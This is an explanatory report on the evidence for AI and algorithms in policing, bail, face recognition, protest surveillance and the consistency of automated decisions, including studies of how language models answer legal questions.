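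The Chicago police did little with their predictions, but the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of people it predicted would offend. It used a simple computer scoring system to list these "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. The deputies looked for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, but the quotation comes from the sheriff's own files.

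A separate program flagged schoolchildren. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*, the program could mark a pupil as at risk for a single D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a crime. A large share of ordinary teenagers meet these criteria, so there must have been many false alarms.

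In 2022 a spokeswoman for the sheriff said the programme had reduced crime, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The Tampa Bay Times, which had exposed the programme in 2020, compared Pasco with the largest nearby police jurisdictions and found that property crime had fallen by similar amounts there, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This removes the main evidence for the sheriff's claim, though it cannot establish what effect the programme had. If the visits drove a burglar's family into the next county, Pasco's figures would improve with no fall in burglaries across Florida.

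The sheriff settled the lawsuit in December 2024, just before trial. His office admitted that the visits had violated the US Constitution in three ways. Deputies had exceeded any visitor's right to knock on a door, had interfered with family relationships, and had restricted the families' liberty without due process. The office promised never to revive the programme, which it had already begun to phase out. A sheriffs' association fund paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The families did eventually influence the state, but they needed more than three years and a non-profit law firm.

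### Using predictions to offer help

In Chicago, a programme called READI used predictions to help choose candidates for a job offer. It combined up to 18 months of paid work with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the thoughts that push a quarrel towards violence and to slow down. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of the programme with 2,456 men. An algorithm picked some from police records, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods suggested others, and a smaller group came from jails and prisons. Random assignment then determined which men received the offer.

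The men were in real danger. Within 20 months, those not offered the programme were the victims of 11 shootings and homicides per 100 men. Just over half of those offered it started.

The main outcome, which combined victimization in shootings and homicides, arrests for those crimes, and arrests for other serious violence, showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent among participants. After adjustment for testing three measures separately, the p-value for that fall was 0.13, so a programme with no effect would produce a result at least this striking about one time in eight. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 2.2 arrests per 100 participants and presents it as an established reduction, which is more than the adjusted figure supports.

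Bhatt and colleagues estimate that READI saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, well above its cost. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.03) because the calculation weights each crime by its social cost, and shootings are extremely costly. This weighting also makes the estimate depend on few events. With roughly 675 participants, 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 is about 15 arrests.

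The results differed by how the men were selected for the programme. Among those referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent and victimizations by 43 per cent, and both results remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The team's earlier working paper, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), reports no significant effect among the men the algorithm picked. Only 37 per cent of those men took up the offer, against 78 per cent of the outreach referrals, so a real benefit would have been harder to detect.

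The men chosen by the algorithm had longer police records and higher predicted risk than those chosen by outreach workers, yet in the control group both sets of men were involved in gun violence about equally often. The outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in the files. They also passed over men who did not seem ready to change. The largest declines came among men who had a high score and were also chosen by an outreach worker. Bhatt and colleagues take this to suggest that people and algorithms choose better together, though they describe the analysis as exploratory.

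The READI trial can't show that the algorithm itself prevented any shootings, because it randomized the offer of help, not the method of choosing recipients. It also provides little evidence about what happened after the job ended, because men could be in the programme for 18 of the 20 months measured. Arnold Ventures' *Evaluation of the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) to Prevent Violence* included a plan to measure outcomes again at 40 months. Still, READI's false alarms cost money but did little other harm, and men could decline the job.

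### What an algorithm might achieve in bail decisions

Bail hearings should suit prediction better than street policing does. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a forecast of whether the defendant, if released, would return to court and avoid committing a crime. Judges make many of these forecasts, so researchers have plenty of data.

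In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used New York City cases to simulate letting an algorithm choose which defendants to release. They estimated that crime would fall by about 25 per cent with the same share of defendants in jail, or that the city could jail about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failure to return to court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, but the simulations also showed fewer new offences. The researchers attribute part of the gain to judges' tendency to treat random noise in a case as meaningful.

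Such simulations lack outcomes for the defendants whom judges jailed, because nobody learns whether they would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the known outcomes come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom a judge jailed, no record shows whether the recommendation was right.

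Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, because the court assigns cases more or less by chance. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, so they know every outcome and don't have to guess. They then have the algorithm jail the ten with the highest scores. If six of those ten missed court, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge, because only 9 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80.

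This method can test only whether an algorithm picks the right extra people to jail. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. That could be too optimistic if a judge had noticed something alarming that was not in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than their records indicated, and still found gains, though smaller ones.

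### What judges did with the scores

Courts have given scores to judges as advice, rather than letting the algorithm decide as it does in the simulation. The most direct test comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use. It rates a defendant's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a violent one. A local table then turns these ratings into a recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose what the table recommends for each combination of ratings. This gives local people a say in the system, but it also means that two defendants with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties.

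*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the Dane County trial. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived and gave the judge a printout of the scores only for even-numbered cases, so which cases came with scores was practically random. Judges could follow, modify or ignore the recommendation. In every case they also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the defence lawyer told them about the defendant's job and family.

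Receiving the scores made little overall difference to the judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared the decisions of judges without the scores, the decisions of judges with them, and the recommendations on their own. The recommendations did not make judges more accurate in deciding who needed cash bail. Following them automatically would have led to worse decisions, so the disappointing results in Dane County cannot be blamed on judges who ignored the recommendations.

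Judges in Virginia did respond to risk scores, which they were given for sentencing, a later stage than bail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less. They also remained lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old.

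This leniency explains some of the gap between simulated and actual gains. A simulation counts every release of a young, high-risk defendant as a mistake, even though the judge may know the risk and accept it. The tools also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a machine-learning model trained on New York's own cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a handful of facts, most of which are already in the judge's file, so an experienced judge learns less from it. Neither study therefore shows whether a stronger model would work in practice, since Dane County used a simpler tool and the New York simulation didn't test whether judges would follow the model.

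The trials may give a wrong estimate of the effect of everyday use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and found that the estimated effect depends on how they respond. A judge who receives a score in every second case may treat it differently from one who always receives one. He may also apply what he learns from the scores to cases without them, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike than they should.

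Requiring judges to follow the algorithm would give it its full effect, good or bad. Defendants would then lose the chance to persuade a judge that the score is wrong about them. Young defendants would also lose the leniency that judges in Virginia showed them, unless lawmakers wrote it into the formula.

### The EU ban and the British tools

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

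Because of the word "solely", police may still use software that weighs a suspect's known offences alongside an officer's own assessment. The Act treats such tools as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight. Maps that forecast crime by place generally fall outside the ban, since they don't score individuals. The first Chicago list might also have fallen outside it, because its model predicted who would become a homicide victim, and the ban covers only predictions of who will offend.

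The Act does not bind police in Britain, where person-based tools remain in use. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 11 police forces that had used tools to predict or profile individuals and 32 that had used geographic ones. Probation staff in England and Wales also rely on a scored assessment called OASys. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data could help predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the project was for research only.

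The plan, reported in 2026, to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls goes further, because it is meant to direct the police. If those men have already been reported for several assaults, the police would have facts to act on, and might protect likely victims as well as watch the men. If the ranking relies on weaker signs, such as where a man lives or whom he knows, it would come closer to what the EU has banned.

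## Does AI surveillance reduce crime, and does it also reduce protest?

Face recognition compares faces on camera with photographs of people the police already want to find. It does not predict who will offend, so it avoids much of the guesswork behind the lists in Chicago and Pasco County. But the police have to scan everyone in a street to find the few people on their list, and a state can add protesters to that list as easily as it can add burglars.

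### How recognition could prevent a crime

Live face recognition turns each passing face into a string of numbers and measures how similar the face is to the photographs on a watchlist. If the similarity passes a threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but flags more innocent ones. Retrospective face recognition starts from a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's camera, and searches a large collection of photographs for likely matches. Number-plate readers check passing cars against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Many also store the time and place of every sighting, so detectives can later look up which cars were near a burglary.

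AI surveillance may deter a burglar who expects a camera to identify him. It may also help police catch a wanted man before his next offence, and help detectives solve more cases, which takes some offenders off the streets and makes punishment more likely for the rest. Deterrence works only on people who know about the cameras and think before they act. A faster arrest prevents crime only if the person would otherwise have offended again and the courts then detain or supervise him. Arrest counts are therefore a poor measure of how much crime a system prevents.

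### What ordinary cameras achieve

The largest body of evidence concerns cameras without AI. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television, mostly from Britain and the United States. Each evaluation measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a comparison area. If crimes fell from 100 to 80 in the camera area and from 100 to 91 in the comparison area, the ratio of 91 to 80 would be about 1.14. This was also the average ratio across the 76 evaluations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.22. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a research summary for British police, reports this as 13 per cent less crime. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) converts the same result to 10 per cent under different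 assumptions.

Crime fell by 37 per cent in car parks and 12 per cent in residential areas, but the 33 evaluations in town and city centres found no significant effect overall. Vehicle crime and property crime each fell by 14 per cent. For violent crime, 29 evaluations found an average reduction of only about 4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. This difference may arise because car thieves can choose when and where to steal, while people who start fights outside pubs are probably not thinking about cameras. Only 6 of the 50 evaluations that could check for displacement found signs of it.

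Assessors disagree about how good this evidence is. The College of Policing rates it as very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues gave the review a low score on a standard checklist and noted that it did not assess the risk of bias in the individual evaluations. Most councils also put cameras where they thought they were needed, not at random. Cameras can also seem less effective than they are, because operators notice offences that nobody would have reported, which can raise recorded crime.

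Piza and colleagues found that camera schemes in which staff watched the footage live cut crime by 15 per cent, while schemes that only recorded had no significant effect. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from AI, because software could watch thousands of screens that no council could afford to staff. But staff who noticed a crime sometimes had trouble alerting the police. In an older study of 13 English projects, which Gaffney and colleagues summarise, control-room staff who saw a crime in progress often had no direct line to the police and had to dial 999, and their calls got no priority. Cameras also reduced crime much more when combined with several other measures, such as lighting and fencing, than on their own.

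### Face recognition and violence in US cities

American police forces began using face recognition at different times. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* uses these dates to estimate the technology's effect on violent crime in 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. Its difference-in-differences method compares the change in violence in cities that adopted the software with the change over the same years in cities that had not yet adopted it. Homicide and other serious violence fell in the adopting cities relative to the others, most of all in those that adopted early. Racial gaps in arrests for violent offences did not widen.

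The comparison accounts for permanent differences between cities and trends that affect all of them, but not for whatever else changed in a city around the time its police bought the software. For example, a department with new money for face recognition may also have new money for detectives. Early adopters may have had larger reductions because police learn to use the tool better over time, as the study suggests, or because well-run departments buy new technology first. Face recognition was also far less accurate in the early 2000s than it is now, so it probably caused little of any fall in crime in those years.

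However, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found a racial disparity. Where police had face recognition, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for white people than in otherwise similar cities. Data from one year are weaker evidence of cause than a study that follows cities over time, but this study covers far more cities.

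A student thesis by Gao studied Chicago, where police began using face recognition in 2013. It found that use of the technology correlated with fewer vehicle thefts, but not with homicide, robbery or assault. One city's crime figures can change for many reasons, so this is weak evidence for or against the technology.

### The London figures

British police have published impressive figures on live face recognition, and they produced nearly all of them themselves. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) describes a trial on Croydon's high street in south London from October 2025 to March 2026. Officers fixed cameras to lampposts instead of using a van, ran 24 operations and made 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier,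 and offences against women and girls were 21 per cent lower.

At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, roughly 2 per cent of the six months. The rest of the time, they could deter only people who didn't know they were off. If the cameras caused the fall, they must have done so mainly by removing active offenders. That is possible, since 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon.

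But the 10.5 per cent is a before-and-after figure, with no similar high street for comparison. The police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and they sent specialist and neighbourhood officers to every operation, so the fall may be due to crime returning to its usual level or to the extra officers.

The number of people scanned for each arrest varies widely. The Croydon row below uses the Metropolitan Police's own figures. The Westminster row uses police data reported in Westminster Extra's *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*, and the Essex row uses figures from The Guardian, cited in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

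| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Westminster, 2025 | 1 million | 147 | 6,800 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |

The police in Croydon counted one false alert, and officers soon let that person go. By that count, nearly all the alerts that led to a stop were correct, whereas most people on a typical list of predicted offenders are wrongly flagged. Recognising someone is much easier than predicting what they will do. The count doesn't include wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

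Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, partly credits facial recognition for London's low murder rate. The city had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Rowley also says his force now arrests 1,000 more offenders each month. Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That is about 80 a month, so the great majority of the extra arrests must have come from other police work.

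A commentary in UnHerd (2026) argues the opposite, that live face recognition is unlikely to prevent any crime. The evidence doesn't justify that confidence either. Some of the people arrested in Croydon would surely have offended again, but nobody knows how many.

### Crime also fell for other reasons

American homicides fell by about 18 per cent in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States* (2026). The homicide rate, about 4.2 per 100,000 people, is the lowest in FBI figures going back to 1960. Companies that sell face recognition or number-plate readers could point to many cities among their customers that became safer.

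The experts Pew Charitable Trusts consulted offered other explanations, including more federal money for cities, more focused police work and community programmes against violence. Homicides had also jumped by 29 per cent in 2020, so part of the decline may be a return to normal after the pandemic year. LELDF's *More Policing, Less Murder* (2025) credits a revival of stops and arrests. Consistent with this, it found that murders began to fall earlier in cities where police activity recovered earlier. But it covers only 15 cities, and LELDF, an American fund that supports police officers in legal trouble, has an interest in the answer.

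Other crimes fell too. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026) reports 27 per cent fewer vehicle thefts in 2025 than in 2024, 17 per cent fewer residential burglaries and 10 per cent less shoplifting. When so many kinds of crime fall together, a tool that helps mainly with one or two of them can't explain much of the decline. The criminologist Adam Gelb, who heads the Council, points out that crime is falling in cities with different politics, economies and policing strategies (KTVU, *US homicides on pace for a historic low in 2026, report finds*, 2026). But homicides rose in about a third of the 30 cities in his sample in the first half of 2026, including by 55 per cent in San Francisco.

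A city's own crime figures can be badly misleading about whether face recognition works when murder rates are changing across the country. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that New Orleans was reconsidering its ban after homicides had risen by 67 per cent in two years. Murders in the 70 largest American cities then fell by 32 per cent between 2021 and 2024, by LELDF's count. A city that bought face recognition in 2021 and did nothing else could have expected about a third fewer murders three years later, even if the software had no effect.

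### Britain's PoliceAI centre

PoliceAI, Britain's new national centre, is meant mainly to save officers time. Software can cut the time needed to remove sensitive details from police video by up to 60 per cent, according to a letter from Katz (2026), a government minister in the House of Lords. The UK government expects such tools to save a million hours a year if all 43 forces use them.

The centre is part of a £140 million programme that will also triple the number of live face recognition units. A further £16.5 million will fund software that transcribes emergency calls, looks for links between crime reports and passes less urgent calls to the right person. According to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, police forces had previously paid for most of their AI projects from their own budgets and were accountable for them to locally elected commissioners.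 Central funding brings expertise and a common standard, but it also gives local voters less influence over some of the decisions.

The government's announcement gives no estimate of how much crime the centre will prevent. Detectives with less paperwork could solve more cases, but that would lead to more convictions only if the courts could handle the extra defendants.

PoliceAI will have outside experts test its models for accuracy and bias, and it promised a public registry of police AI tools by autumn 2026. Neither the tests nor the registry would show whether the tools reduce crime. The planned trials could show this if the government chose the participating forces at random. But the government has already announced that all forces will get the tools for sorting digital evidence in 2027, which leaves little time to learn from a disappointing result.

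### Testing whether face recognition suppresses unrest

The best study of face recognition and protest is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether local governments in China buy the technology because of unrest and whether it then prevents further unrest. The researchers matched 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. The reports came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news articles. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between face recognition companies and public security agencies, such as the police. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

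The unit of analysis was the prefecture, an area below the province that usually consists of a city and its surroundings. Prefectures that had more unrest in one quarter bought more face recognition in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 events) was associated with an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases (roughly 0.7 contracts). Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it, so the authorities seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

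A factory closure might have both caused unrest and changed what a city could afford, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a cause of unrest that has little to do with city budgets. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, many of them combined with whether people elsewhere in China were protesting that day. A thunderstorm has little effect on a quiet day, but when protest is spreading, local weather can affect whether people in a given city come out. Unrest that the procedure attributed to these conditions also led to more purchases, with an estimated effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

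They could not answer the second question by simply comparing places with and without the technology. Since restless cities buy more of it, face recognition would seem to cause unrest. They asked instead whether the same weather produced less unrest in prefectures that already had more face recognition:

unrest = a × weather + b × earlier purchases + c × (weather × earlier purchases) + controls

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the conditions, and all quantities are in standard deviations. If the technology helps to suppress unrest, c should be negative. In the basic version, a is 0.92 and c is −0.23. So when weather rises by one standard deviation, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture with average purchases, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, in one with purchases one standard deviation above average. The effect of the weather fell by half or more where the police had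 also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

To check whether prefectures that buy a lot of software simply have better governments, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, and found no significant reduction in unrest. Earlier unrest by itself also did not change how weather affected unrest in a place. Ambitious local leaders might have been suppressing protest by other means, but the researchers found no sign that leaders' chances of promotion explained the pattern.

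The evidence is good but not overwhelming. In the basic version, c is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it reaches the usual 5 per cent level when the researchers allow for population. They did not assign the technology at random, so police who bought it may have changed their methods in other ways at the same time. The unrest data come from news reports in a country that censors its press. The researchers argue that censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and they found similar results for protests and for less sensitive events. But if a city silenced journalists as it installed cameras, the data would still understate its unrest. The researchers do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

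The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest produced about 10 more software products (49 per cent) over the next two years, many of them for commercial customers. The contracts also tripled the chance that a company would begin to export. Police in other countries can therefore end up using tools developed partly for local political control.

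Beraja and colleagues did not measure crime, so their study can't show whether surveillance also made Chinese cities safer. Cameras may deter protest more easily than violence. Protesters gather in public, usually by arrangement, and have time to consider what could happen if they are recognized. Each also knows that the march will go ahead without them, so even a modest risk of losing their job may keep them at home. The people who commit most violence are less likely to weigh such risks, which fits the weak results for CCTV and violent crime.

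### Detention before the protest

Police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the code of the platform's mobile app and reported in 2019 that the app treated lawful behaviour as suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door. According to a government bulletin that journalists obtained the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps.

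Like the programs in Chicago and Pasco County, this system tried to predict which individuals were dangerous, but it covered a whole population, and police could send the people it flagged to camps. Chinese officials say that their measures ended terrorist attacks in the region. Even if attacks did stop, no one can separate the software's effect from the effect of locking up a large part of the adult population. Police also faced no consequences for mistaken flags, because the people harmed had no court in which to contest them.

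Police in Moscow have used face recognition more narrowly. In 2019 they identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and arrested him in the metro some days later. In 2022 they also began detaining people before protests took place. On public holidays, when they expected demonstrations, they stopped known activists and some journalists whom the metro's cameras had recognised, and typically held them for a few hours. The Russian rights group OVD-Info counted dozens of such detentions on one holiday in June 2022.

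Holding someone in a police station for a few hours can keep them away from a demonstration, and the state avoids pictures of officers beating a crowd. Nobody can count the protests that would otherwise have happened. In 2022, Russia also introduced long prison sentences for criticising the war in Ukraine, which would have reduced protest to some extent even without cameras.

### Does law or capability make the difference?

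London's cameras, like Moscow's, compare people in a public place with a list. According to Statewatch, the Metropolitan Police first used live face recognition at a protest in May 2026, at the Unite the Kingdom march. British watchlists generally consist of people wanted by the police. The Metropolitan Police draws up a new list no more than 24 hours before each operation and deletes it afterwards. Someone who only wants to march should therefore have nothing to fear, but people who distrust the police may still stay at home.

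So the main difference is who can be put on the list and who can enforce limits on it. Detroit shows that legal limits can work even after police have the technology. Three people there sued after face recognition misidentified them, and a 2024 settlement tightened the rules. Police then used face recognition nine times in 2025, down 91 per cent from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

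Legal rights protect people only if the police have to obey them, as they did in Detroit. Russia's constitution also guarantees peaceful assembly. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights, but Russia had already left the European human rights convention, so its police could ignore the judgment.

Legal limits can also weaken when voters are frightened. During the crime wave of 2022, Dave reported that Virginia had repealed its ban on local police use of face recognition a year after approving it. In Britain, the rules came largely from the police. Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, complained in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that live face recognition lacked clear legal authority. Two months later, the High Court found the police policy lawful, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner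 to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), which also announced an expansion in the West End.

Somebody also has to check that officers follow the rules. Number-plate systems log every search, and this summer a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the logs led one department in Georgia to dismiss five officers. But City Journal also reports that prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a detective with misusing the system after he had been assigned to investigate a colleague for the same thing.

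Surveillance capability matters mainly because it lets a government carry out a change of rules faster and more cheaply. A government that wanted to keep a thousand known activists away from a square once needed many officers who knew their faces and were willing to follow them. With face recognition cameras already installed, it needs a new watchlist and far fewer people. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

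## Are automated decisions more predictable for the people they affect?

The American asylum system assigns cases to officers and judges largely by chance, and the result can depend heavily on who hears the case. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), analysed the decisions of 884 asylum officers and 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, 60 per cent of the officers granted asylum to Chinese applicants at rates more than 50 per cent above or below the regional average. Individual officers' rates ranged from zero to 68 per cent. If a single program decided every case, the result would not depend on which officer or judge an applicant was assigned.

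The officers might have had different cases. A 2008 report on immigration courts by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, therefore adjusted for differences between applicants. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were still at least four times as likely to win asylum before the most lenient judge as before the strictest. In 13 courts, the same was true of people who applied as a defence against deportation.

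When a court assigns cases at random, its judges should get about the same mix, according to *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* from TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University. TRAC warns against comparing judges in different courts. In its *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, Chinese applicants won more than 65 per cent of their cases and Mexican applicants 15 per cent, so a court with many Mexican applicants could have a low grant rate even if its judges were perfectly consistent.

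The same judge can also decide similar cases differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar cases and found that most judges decided both cases in a pair the same way only 60 to 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. Two different judges agreed only slightly more often than chance. Some of these differences may be justified, since similar cases are not identical. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that Louisiana judges gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, which is harder to justify. The more famous claim that parole judges are more lenient after a meal break is disputed.

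### Noise and bias

Noise is scatter between decisions that ought to be the same, and bias is an error that they share. If officials award points or months in prison, their errors can be added up like this:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the usual measure of spread. The formula holds because each error equals the average error plus a deviation from it. When we square that sum and average over all decisions, the cross term vanishes because the deviations average to zero.

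Suppose officials score disability claims from 0 to 100, and a claimant should get 50. If the officials are unbiased and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their mean squared error is 100. Software that always gives 42 has no variation and a bias of 8 points, so its mean squared error is 64, which is better. If it always gives 38, its bias is 12 points and its mean squared error is 144, which is worse. The software's errors all fall in the same direction, as they did in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that miscalculated many people's welfare debts by applying one method to all of them.

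Even the program with the lower mean squared error could be worse for this claimant than the officials. If she needs 45 points to get the benefit, that program would always refuse her and everyone like her, while about 31 per cent of the officials would refuse her, assuming their scores follow a bell curve. Another official might decide differently, but running the same program again would not change the result. But once somebody discovers the program's bias, a single correction fixes it for everyone, whereas getting hundreds of officials to score more consistently takes years of training and supervision.

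An agency can measure noise by giving the same file to ten officials and comparing their decisions. Measuring bias also requires knowing the right decision, but in asylum cases the agency rarely finds out whether a refused applicant was really in danger. It is therefore much easier for a government to prove that its software is consistent than that it is right.

Removing noise can still improve decisions considerably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, highlights a result from the New York bail research by Kleinberg and colleagues. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model would also learn the judges' shared errors, so its advantage probably came from leaving out the random variation in their decisions.

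### Fixed rules and retrained models

Software removes noise only if it is consistent, and the simplest kind usually is. More than a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people need help most urgently. A fixed scheme converts the answers into points, so the same answers produce the same score whoever is on duty. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to rank households in St. Louis. Chance affected only the order of households with equal scores, and when the researchers shuffled those ties, the rankings still had a correlation above 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

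Critics say that the questionnaire is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, so it may have reduced noise but added bias. Noise can also enter before the calculation. A man may tell one interviewer about his drug use and hide it from another, and the formula will then give him different scores.

A model that learns from past cases gives the same file the same score as long as nobody changes the model. But agencies retrain models when newer records come in. A woman might score 61 in March, just above the 60 points needed for home care. If the agency retrains its model in April, the same file might score 58, and she may not know that there is a new version. A newly hired official might also have refused her, but he would have affected only his own cases, while a retrained model can change everybody's score on the same day. The agency could keep the old version, but the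 records behind it would describe the population less and less well.

### Do language models decide identical cases alike?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a whole case file, which a points formula cannot. But it can give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 American appeal cases in which the judges had split two to one. They asked three leading models of the time which side should win, 20 times per case in identical words. They set each model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Claude 3.5 still changed its answer at least once in 10.6 per cent of the cases, GPT-4o in 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4 per cent.

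The model's answers probably contradict each other for technical rather than legal reasons. Companies spread the work over many computers, and small differences in how these computers round numbers or order their calculations can tip a close choice. An expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound legal analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in the weight given to each argument.

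These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Opus changed 1.1 per cent of its verdicts over ten identical repeats, though it was not tested on the same appeal cases. Inconsistency also seems to be concentrated in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each and gave the same verdict every time for 40 of them. For the other ten pairs, two runs contradicted each other about a third of the time. If legal cases behave similarly, this inconsistency would affect applicants with borderline cases far more than those with overwhelming ones.

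The results are much better where the rule is clear. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on nine invented decisions about loans, medical priority and student appeals. In one, the rules required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672. Some versions added a harrowing story about losing a home, and others added a neutral passage of the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. The story changed the approval rate by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. Decisions differed in 2.9 per cent of matched pairs, about as often in the applicant's favour as against, even though the researchers had allowed some randomness in the models' output.

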